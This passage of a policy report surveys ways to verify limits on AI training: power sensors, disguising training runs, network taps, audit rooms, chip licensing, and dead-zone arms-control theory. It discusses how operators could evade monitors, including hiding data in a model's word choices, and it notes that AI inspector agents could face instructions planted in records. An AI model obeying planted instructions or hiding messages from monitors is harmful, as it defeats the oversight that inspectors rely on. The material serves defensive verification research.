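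*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts these swings at tens of megawatts per data centre, repeating between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Grid engineers study them because oscillations this slow can travel a long way. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida set off a 200-megawatt oscillation that reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes.

Inference lacks the shared rhythm of training because users send requests at different times and need answers of different lengths, so the software adds and removes requests at every step. The chips' power still fluctuates, but not in unison. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training peaks came within about 3 per cent of the available power, because so many chips peaked together. Inference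 left about 21 per cent unused.

A chip working alone has no other chips to wait for, so a sensor next to it needs a different signal. The best clue is a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip spends more of its time moving data to and from memory and less on arithmetic. Inference has no backward pass and no weight update.

### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia chips measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and other quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They trained a model in 867 of the runs and used a finished one for inference in 352. The other 185 included activities such as mining cryptocurrency, rendering video and leaving the chip idle. They used the readings to build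 a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught about 99 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. Rahman and Tajdari also left each of nine chip models out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on the omitted model. It made no mistakes on eight of them and was over 99 per cent accurate on the ninth. Inspectors might therefore not need new examples every time Nvidia releases a chip.

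Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. It learned to catch every disguise for which it had examples, but a real evader would not supply examples. The more useful test was whether it could catch a disguise left out of its examples. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of the disguised training. It did far better on training that used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6 per cent. That is encouraging because any large run needs many chips, but the biggest machines in the study had only eight.

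Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become a more important clue as disguises improve. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, so it should use about three times the energy. But an inspector doesn't know how much text the chips have processed, so energy use alone can't distinguish training on one page from inference on three.

The method's main weakness is that the readings reach the inspector through software the operator controls. A dishonest operator could send false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their result holds only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings.

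### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and sampled the current 10 million times a second. The inspector owns the probe in this arrangement, even though the operator controls all the software on the chip.

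Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, of which 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work. The AI recordings covered 17 openly available language models. A classifier sorted the recordings into the three groups with 97 per cent accuracy, including for language models that were not among its examples. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Cheaper equipment might be good enough, since accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one in every 256 samples.

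The study used only one chip, so it could not show that the method works on others. Its inference recordings covered a model processing a prompt but not generating an answer, which would be a large part of the permitted work on a chip that serves customers.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, filled some of that gap with 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, including both prompt reading and answer writing. Kimpson's program learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything else. An inspector using it would need no examples of training or of disguises.

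On the day of the test, Kimpson's program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. It typically raised the alarm about three seconds after an episode began, and it raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. The test was fairly easy in that the model had only 168 million weights and Kimpson did not try the program against an operator who adapts to it.

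The method also depends on complete and accurate recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the program sounded the alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. So many false alarms would make the program useless, but an inspector would notice them. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous because the program can then miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would alert the inspector. Inspectors can expose some of these failures, but not all, by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off.

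### A simulated meter for a whole site

If each of Abilene's eight buildings holds 50,000 chips, inspectors would need about 400,000 probes to cover the site. A single meter on the main supply would be much simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how well such a meter could detect one large, synchronised training run.

The researchers had no suitable measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. In some simulations a large training run took up 90 per cent of the site's peak computing power, and in others inference took up the same share. Several smaller jobs used the rest, some of them training and others fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The detector had to classify the largest job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

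A simple test for power swings at one fixed frequency works only while the swings keep a steady rhythm. In a real training run, an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow every step for seconds or hours, because all the other chips have to wait. In the simulations, even moderate drift in the frequency cut the test's success rate from 98 per cent to 23 per cent.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It has three steps:

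1. A program cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency in each piece.
2. It looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next.
3. If the best path it finds is strong enough, it reports training.

The threshold allowed false alarms in only 1 per cent of five-minute windows without a large training run. At that setting, the program detected between 96 and 100 per cent of training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. The meter could be simple, but it had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 per cent because the averaging blurred the rhythm.

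How well these figures apply to a real data centre depends on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements but could not test it thoroughly, because companies keep the power records of whole sites private. The evidence for the inference part is weaker, because Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed it themselves and have not checked it against real power records. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector will produce more false alarms.

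Vercellino and colleagues have published measurements that could help test such simulations. They recorded the power draw of real training, fine-tuning and inference jobs ten times a second. Their largest jobs used 64 chips, four in each of 16 servers, so the data do not cover what happens when tens of thousands of chips pause together.

### The easiest sensor to install has the weakest evidence

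The percentages in the table describe different tasks, so a higher one does not necessarily mean a better method.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the sensor | The operator, unless special hardware prevents tampering | The inspector | The inspector |
| Where the sensor is | Inside each chip | On one chip's power cable | On the site's power supply |
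| Data | Real, from machines with up to eight chips | Real, from one chip | Simulated |
| Without disguise | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Hardest disguise | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

A site meter would be easy to install and hard for the operator to falsify, but the only evidence for it comes from a simulation. The chip's own readings have the broadest evidence from real hardware but are the easiest to falsify. A probe on the cable is also supported by evidence from real hardware and belongs to the inspector, but each chip needs its own probe.

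Inspectors could reduce that burden by probing a random sample. If a hidden run used a tenth of a site's chips, the chance that 50 probes would all miss it would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. But the operator could see the probes and keep the hidden run away from them, so inspectors would have to move the probes without warning.

### What disguise costs the operator

Disguises lowered detection in all three of these studies, but the most effective ones usually had a drawback. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would lengthen a 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days. Their classifier caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises, even when it had no examples of the disguise being tested.

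Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, making 46 combinations. Their detector still caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The best disguise they found overall hid 73 per cent of windows. In small experiments on a real chip, the most effective disguises required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train a model to the same standard.

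A commercial developer would be unlikely to double its computing bill, but a government might if it believed the model would give it a military advantage. Better algorithms could also offset the extra cost, cancelling out a 93 per cent increase in about seven months if they became three times as efficient each year. The experiments used a model with only 30 million weights, so the increase could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

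The rhythm can also disappear for innocent reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing the cluster's power to protect the electrical system removed the training pulses with less than a 3 per cent effect on performance. *EasyRider* notes that some proposed data centres have failed to get permission because training could destabilise the grid, so more operators will probably install smoothing.

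The most serious practical objection to the site meter is that equipment inside the building could smooth the load before the meter measures it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested partial smoothing, but not smoothing strong enough to flatten the load. They suggest that inspectors could put a meter between the chips and any smoothing equipment. Inspectors may then need the operator's permission to go deep inside the building, and the main attraction of a site meter was that they could stay outside.

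### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but the site detector produces a new result every five minutes. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so at a site that is keeping the rules, inspectors should expect

288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms a day

If the alarms are independent of one another, the chance of a whole day without one is 0.99^288, or about 6 per cent.

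Combining the results over a day makes them much more useful. An undisguised training run, detected in 96 per cent of windows, would set off about 276 alarms a day. If inspectors acted only after ten alarms in one day, a compliant site would reach that threshold by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand, while an undisguised run would usually reach it within an hour.

Kimpson and colleagues used a more refined rule, a running score that rises when a window looks like training and falls when it doesn't. Their program flags the site if the score passes a threshold. In theory, the chance of ever flagging a compliant site is at most one in a thousand, no matter how long inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the program raised three false alarms.

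They then tested the rule on 200 simulated runs that used the disguise that hid training best. It flagged 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Of the 26 runs it missed, 25 produced so little evidence in each window that the score would not have grown on average, however long the inspectors watched.

The calculation is valid only if one false alarm does not make the next more likely. At a real site, a faulty controller or a regularly scheduled job could trigger the detector in window after window, and a compliant site might reach ten alarms in less than an hour. To avoid this, inspectors would have to learn how each site normally behaves, ideally during a period when they know nobody is training a model there.

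Sensors on individual chips could produce far more alarms. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours corresponds to 2.7 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, the 50,000 chips in one Abilene building would generate about 136,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, which none of the single-chip experiments could test.

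### Is the training run a restricted one?

Even if the detector correctly identifies training, the inspector still doesn't know whether the run breaks a rule. The three detection studies were all designed to identify a kind of computation, not to establish whether a run had passed a FLOP threshold or what the model was for. A medical model and a weapons model of the same size could produce the same power readings.

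The power draw of many permitted jobs also rises and falls regularly. In the simulated site, this pattern repeated 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during large training runs, so an inspector could not always tell them apart by frequency. If an agreement allowed fine-tuning and small training runs, a detector would keep finding them at sites that were following the rules. It could also miss reinforcement learning, because much of a run consists of inference and might not show the pattern at all.

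Some jobs that are not training draw power in a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of these, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and the cycling of a power controller. Three classifiers labelled each of the five as training at least 97 per cent of the time, because they respond to the regular cycle regardless of what produces it. An ordinary overnight job that puts a large batch of questions to a finished model might be mislabelled in the same way.

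An inspector can roughly estimate how large a run could be from how long the rhythm lasts. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP performs only about 3.5 × 10^25 in ten days, so if the rhythm lasted ten days, the site could not have completed a 10^26 FLOP run by itself in that time. After 60 days the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which could be one run at twice the limit or three runs below it. The power readings do not show whether the operator started a new model or continued training the old one.

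A site's total energy use might seem a better way to estimate the amount of computation, since every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The basic relation is

energy used = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

The inspector can measure only the energy used. The energy per operation depends on the precision and values of the numbers. In the experiments it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The same energy use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

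Kimpson and colleagues then asked how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from an inspector with a perfect power meter. They assumed that the inspector could confirm the declared work and its number format. They measured the hidden computation relative to the most that the chip could have done in that format in the same time. They calculated an upper limit of 1.16 times this capacity, which is above one because the chip computes faster in some other formats. In experiments on a real chip, they hid 0.41 times its capacity without exceeding the energy that the declared work could have used.

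If 0.41 held for the 100,000-chip cluster, whose combined peak is 10^20 operations a second, the operator could hide 4.1 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in 28 days. This estimate is pessimistic because the hidden work in the experiment was simple arithmetic, not training. Inspectors could lower it by rerunning the declared work on their own chips, monitoring the speed of the operator's chips, and making some assumptions about the hidden work. With all three, the upper limit fell to 0.059. But inspectors don't yet have a practical way to check the chips' speed, and even 5.9 per cent of this cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 196 days.

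A power meter gives better evidence that training is under way than of how much computation has gone into it. An inspector who found the power pattern typical of training at a site for two months would have good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, but would need other evidence to check the answer.

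## Checking declared AI work through records and hardware

An operator could explain a suspicious power reading by declaring what its chips had been doing. With the right records, the verifier (the state or agency that checks the declaration) could then test that claim by repeating part of the computation and comparing the result with the one the operator reported.

### Snapshots of a model in training

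Much of the later work builds on a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). (Chinchilla was a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.) The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in software, pauses the chip and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all. The operator stores the copy, and the chip stores the hash.
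2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full sets of weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The operator produces the weights that match each hash and the transcript of the run they came from.
5. On computers that both sides trust, a program retrains a few short segments of the run. Each segment should end close to the next set of saved weights.
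6. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much computation went into the model and what data the operator used.

The snapshots have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand.

The transcript can show whether 60 days of training produced one model or three, which a power meter cannot. An operator might still report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last stopped. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that half-trained weights could not pass as a fresh start.

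Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s, each taking a snapshot every ten days on average, and the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of twice the threshold within a month of its end. (A snapshot from the first half of the run would not show a violation, since the operator might have stopped before crossing the threshold.) To cover ten million faster chips worldwide, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

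Smaller runs are much harder to catch because they use fewer chips. With ten million H100s in the world, finding a run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) would take 2.4 million inspections a year.

Retraining is the weakest step. Chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so a repeated segment only roughly matches the original, and the test has to allow for this. Researchers have constructed fake transcripts that pass an early version of the test, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. Making the operator commit to its training data before the run is a partial defence, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during the run. The scheme also relies on firmware in chips that the operator holds, and many older chips lack the necessary security features.

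### Recording the traffic instead

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, moves the record-keeping out of the AI chips. The design is for two rival states that trust neither each other's chips nor each other's software. Take a customer's question to a chatbot:

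1. The question reaches a group of chips through a network cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable copies all the traffic.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. From then on, the operator cannot alter its records without the change showing.
3. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
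4. The operator stores the traffic, along with a list of which job each stretch of it belongs to.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic, the model and its settings into an isolated audit room inside its own building.
6. The room holds at least three small clusters, one each from the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the job and tests it against the rules.
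7. If the clusters agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

An operator that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the three clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides investigate. Cankaya warns that an operator could pass off cheating as a malfunction, and that a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides would need to test the system for typical faults and agree on how to investigate them.

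Rounding is less of an obstacle here than in Shavit's scheme. Rounding differences come mainly from the order in which chips add numbers. Cankaya argues that an operator can make inference exactly repeatable by recording the type of chip, the software, how the model was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together.

The verifier may need fast commercial chips for the reruns, even if it suspects that someone has tampered with them. In Cankaya's design, a much simpler computer sends these chips the inputs but not the operator's answer, so a corrupted chip cannot simply repeat that answer. The simpler computer then compares the chips' results with the operator's answer.

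### How far 300 checks go

Suppose that 1 per cent of an operator's records are false, and that rerunning a false record always exposes it. The chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951

or about 95 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. The share of false records matters a great deal. If it is 0.1 per cent, 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

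If an operator used 0.4 per cent of the Abilene site for a hidden 10^26 FLOP run, and 0.4 per cent of its records were false as a result, 300 checks would have a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. At 300 checks a day, the chance would reach 97 per cent after three days.

But hidden training may not leave any false records. The taps record only what enters or leaves a group of chips, and training can continue inside the group for weeks while sending almost nothing out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway for a whole data centre and state that it would keep the results of hidden work from leaving but would not prevent the work itself.

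The gateway would also have to stop the operator from smuggling results out in permitted traffic. It overwrites adjustable parts of each data packet with random numbers that neither side controls, and it sends packets on a fixed timetable so that their timing cannot carry a message. The biggest remaining leak is in the chatbot's answers. A model often has several acceptable next words, and the choice among them can encode hidden data. Even with checks on how the model chose its words, the team estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

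200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip busy and the operator controlling every answer. Exact reruns would remove most of the leak.

A company might also never need to take the model off the site, because it could use the model there for research. To find such work, the verifier has to compare what the chips could have done with what the operator declared. The energy experiments showed that power readings can only partly settle this.

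Cankaya also suggests a memory test. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests pieces of it on a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that passes has no room for a hidden model. The test would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of chips and hours for the group's solid-state drives, so the operator would lose working time.

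### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm four claims: the declared work happened as described, it followed the rules, the known clusters did nothing else of significant size, and there are no large undeclared clusters. A cheat needs to get around only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Their report proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

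| Layer | What it could catch | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | False claims about the code, data or model; unreported work | The chips' designers and makers, and seals against tampering | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The taps, and secure computers to analyse the traffic | Taps exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
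| Power and other physical sensors | More activity than the declared work explains | The sensors, and secure computers for reruns | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations known to staff | That someone will speak up, and can do so safely | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Cover stories that do not hold together | That accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon |
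| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Its own agencies or an ally's | Already operating |

The first layer relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it has run. A signed certificate could show that a particular model came from particular code and data. That would give the verifier the most direct view of a chip's work, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip is secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so fixing them may mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

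Taps and sensors avoid this problem because the verifier can add them to existing clusters and choose a supplier it trusts. Sensors also work better when the verifier knows what the operator claims to be running. Kimpson's test, in which the verifier knew this, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of forbidden training, even under five kinds of disguise.

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government would find it hard to keep that many people quiet, but it could give the forbidden project to a small, closely watched team. As AI does more of the research, that team could be even smaller.

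Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems somewhat generous. The taps and the sensors both need secure computers to analyse the evidence, so a cheat who corrupted those computers could defeat both layers. A small, loyal team would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably some intelligence work. But the layers also protect one another, because tampering with thousands of chips takes many people, any of whom might talk.

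### Sites that nobody has declared

Even perfect records from every declared site would prove little if the forbidden training took place elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. But finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

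A site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the chillers resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners do try, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be hard to conceal. A state with one such site could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year while passing every inspection at its declared data centres.

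Instead of looking for buildings, investigators can count chips. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to a company that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the others, leaving perhaps a million. That sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is about the size of Abilene if each chip matches an H100. The missing chips are more likely to be spread among many small owners.

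New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and enter its owner in a directory, as Shavit proposed. Inspectors would then check serial numbers at random to make sure the owner had not secretly sold any chips. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of an agreement, because no new chips could reach them.

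### Hardware that makes some work impractical

Another approach is to make a cluster bad at the forbidden work, so that the verifier has less to check. Five of the eight proposals would limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose slow links between groups of 128 chips.

Suppose that each group's outside link carries at most one gigabit (125 megabytes) a second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up about 200 bytes by the time it goes out to a customer, the group sends

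128 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 51 megabytes per second

which fits comfortably. The 2 terabytes of changes from each training step of a trillion-weight model would take 4.4 hours over the same link, for a step that might otherwise last about a second. Training within a single group would avoid the slow link, but 128 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed can perform only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

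The cap is less effective against reinforcement learning and against training methods that exchange data less often, which researchers are improving. Someone also has to make sure the operator does not add a cable. Shavit considered restricted links as a way to exempt chips used for teaching and small experiments, but left open how an inspector could later verify the operator's connections between them.

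Chips suited only to inference would have similar problems. Two of the eight proposals include limits on a chip's speed or on the precision of the numbers it can handle. A chip restricted to very low-precision numbers would be better at running a finished model than at training one. But developers already train with 8-bit numbers, so the limit would have to be below 8 bits. Even a chip that could not train models could do the inference part of reinforcement learning.

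A chip could also measure its own work and stop when it reaches a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the firmware.

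Ansari cites estimates that secure versions would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. An agreement reached in the next few years would therefore have to work mostly without them.

Licences also raise a political problem, because whoever issues them can shut down another country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator issue its own licences on a few designated chips, where the verifier could see every licence but not refuse one. Another option is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

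### What exists so far

| Component | Stage | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network taps | In commercial use | The German stock exchange operator records its trading traffic with 60 devices |
| Confidential computing (chips that run an agreed program on secret data) | In commercial use | The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic |
| Power probes | Laboratory prototype | Tests on single chips |
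| Exact reruns of inference | Laboratory prototype | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Gateway for a whole data centre | Design and software simulation | The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, and one typical link carries 100,000 |
| Metering and licensing inside chips | Proposal | Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes |
| The complete low-trust system | Proposal | A working draft |

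The stock exchange's taps show that recording traffic at high speed is practical, but not that the equipment would survive a determined opponent. The exchange has no reason to attack its own taps, whereas a state hiding a training run would. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. The demonstration could use just one inference server, one gateway and one machine for checking the records.

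### Keeping the operator's secrets

The main objection to these checks is that the records contain what operators most want to protect. Rerunning a chatbot's answer requires the model's weights and the customer's question. The weights may have cost a great deal to produce, and a thief could copy them without removing the originals. If a military cluster comes under the agreement, its records could reveal targets or weaknesses in the other side's defences. An operator might therefore reasonably refuse inspection even if it was complying with the agreement.

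Cankaya's first proposal is to check the records on the operator's site, so that the traffic, weights and customer data never leave it, even in encrypted form. The audit room could be as small as three server racks, which guards can protect much more thoroughly than a whole data centre. The danger is that some of the computers in the room belong to the verifier and handle the secrets directly. Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter, whereas a slow leak from the main cluster would be tolerable.

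The verdict should also reveal as little as possible. If nothing is wrong, the room might release only the hashes it checked. If there is a violation, it could release the hashes of the suspicious records but not their contents. Even then, a machine set up to cheat could leak one bit of information by causing a fault on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

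Some rules require judging content, such as whether a model was helping to design a weapon. Human inspectors could read the records, but they would remember what they read. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as inspectors, because the operator could wipe their memory afterwards. The agents would need to resist instructions that an operator had planted in the records to fool them.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier would not need any computers on site. The operator would prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, much as the neutron test compares two warheads without revealing their design. Cankaya treats this as a fallback until the proofs require less computation and become more exact.

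The overhead estimates come from zkLLM, a 2024 system, so newer systems may do better. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The processing itself requires about 5 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 can do in less than a second, so the proof took more than a thousand times as long as the processing.

Random sampling keeps even this computation manageable. One chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so three could handle 300 daily checks. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation, so 300 a day would need 28 chips, a negligible share of a 200,000-chip cluster. This estimate assumes that a trend measured on much smaller models continues.

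The amount of computation is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for inference. The proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the answer in the proof can differ slightly from the one in the operator's records. To match it exactly, the proof would have to reproduce every rounding step, and nobody yet knows how much computation that would add. Standard proofs also reveal the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which companies often keep secret.

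Military clusters remain the hardest case. Exempting them would give a state an obvious place to run forbidden training. To include them, the verifier would still need taps on the military network, because even a good proof would cover only the records that the taps had captured. Inspectors would also have to visit from time to time to make sure that no cable bypassed the taps.

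## Where launchers and AI clusters are alike and where they differ

An inspector checking what a cluster computes may also learn things that no agreement covers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this is a bigger obstacle for some technologies than for others. Their theory uses two properties:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell one use of a technology from another. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its owner develops and deploys it, and how fast the owner can convert it from one use to the other.
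- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap equipment tends to spread further.

A verifier needs more access when two uses of a technology look alike. If the technology is also highly integrated, that access exposes more sensitive information, such as companies' trade secrets or weaknesses in other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

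### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so they counted 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements. | 16 episodes, including warships and artillery. States often agreed limits, with few or no inspections. |
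| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear materials. States reached some agreements, a few with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of verification. |

Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Inspectors would have had to visit both programmes, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos while the space rockets still stood on open pads, so satellites could distinguish them. This allowed the two countries to agree on limits without inspections.

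A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the technologies and the outcomes. Politics also played a part, since relations between the superpowers were worsening when the anti-satellite talks failed. The two scholars accept that technology makes agreement harder or easier but does not decide the result.

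### Placing Lance and AI clusters

Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. By that measure Lance was easy to distinguish, since no civilian needs a missile launcher. But a treaty on nuclear warheads would require an outsider to tell a nuclear Lance from a conventional one. This was very hard from a distance because crews used the same vehicles for both, kept the missile under canvas and could swap the warhead in the field.

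Lance falls somewhere in the middle on integration. It had no civilian use, but short-range missiles are more integrated with the rest of an army than intercontinental ones are. Vaynman and Volpe cite Iskander, which Russia has spread across 12 brigades of its ground forces. A foreign inspector at a Lance battery might have learned how the surrounding troops hid and moved, but little about the American economy. That puts Lance closer to nuclear materials, which states have allowed inspectors to examine, than to the dead zone.

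Like dual-capable launchers, AI clusters are hard to distinguish by use, and inspecting them would expose more. The same chips in the same building can do permitted or restricted work, and the operator switches between the two by loading different software. Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium, higher than data (low) or algorithms (very low).

AI clusters rate high on integration, though there is a case for a lower rating because the largest cost billions of dollars and have few owners, much like nuclear plants. But what an inspection exposes depends on the work done at the site, and three companies share Colossus 2. Some clusters may also do intelligence or military work. If states confined very large training runs to a few dedicated sites, inspectors there would see much less unrelated work.

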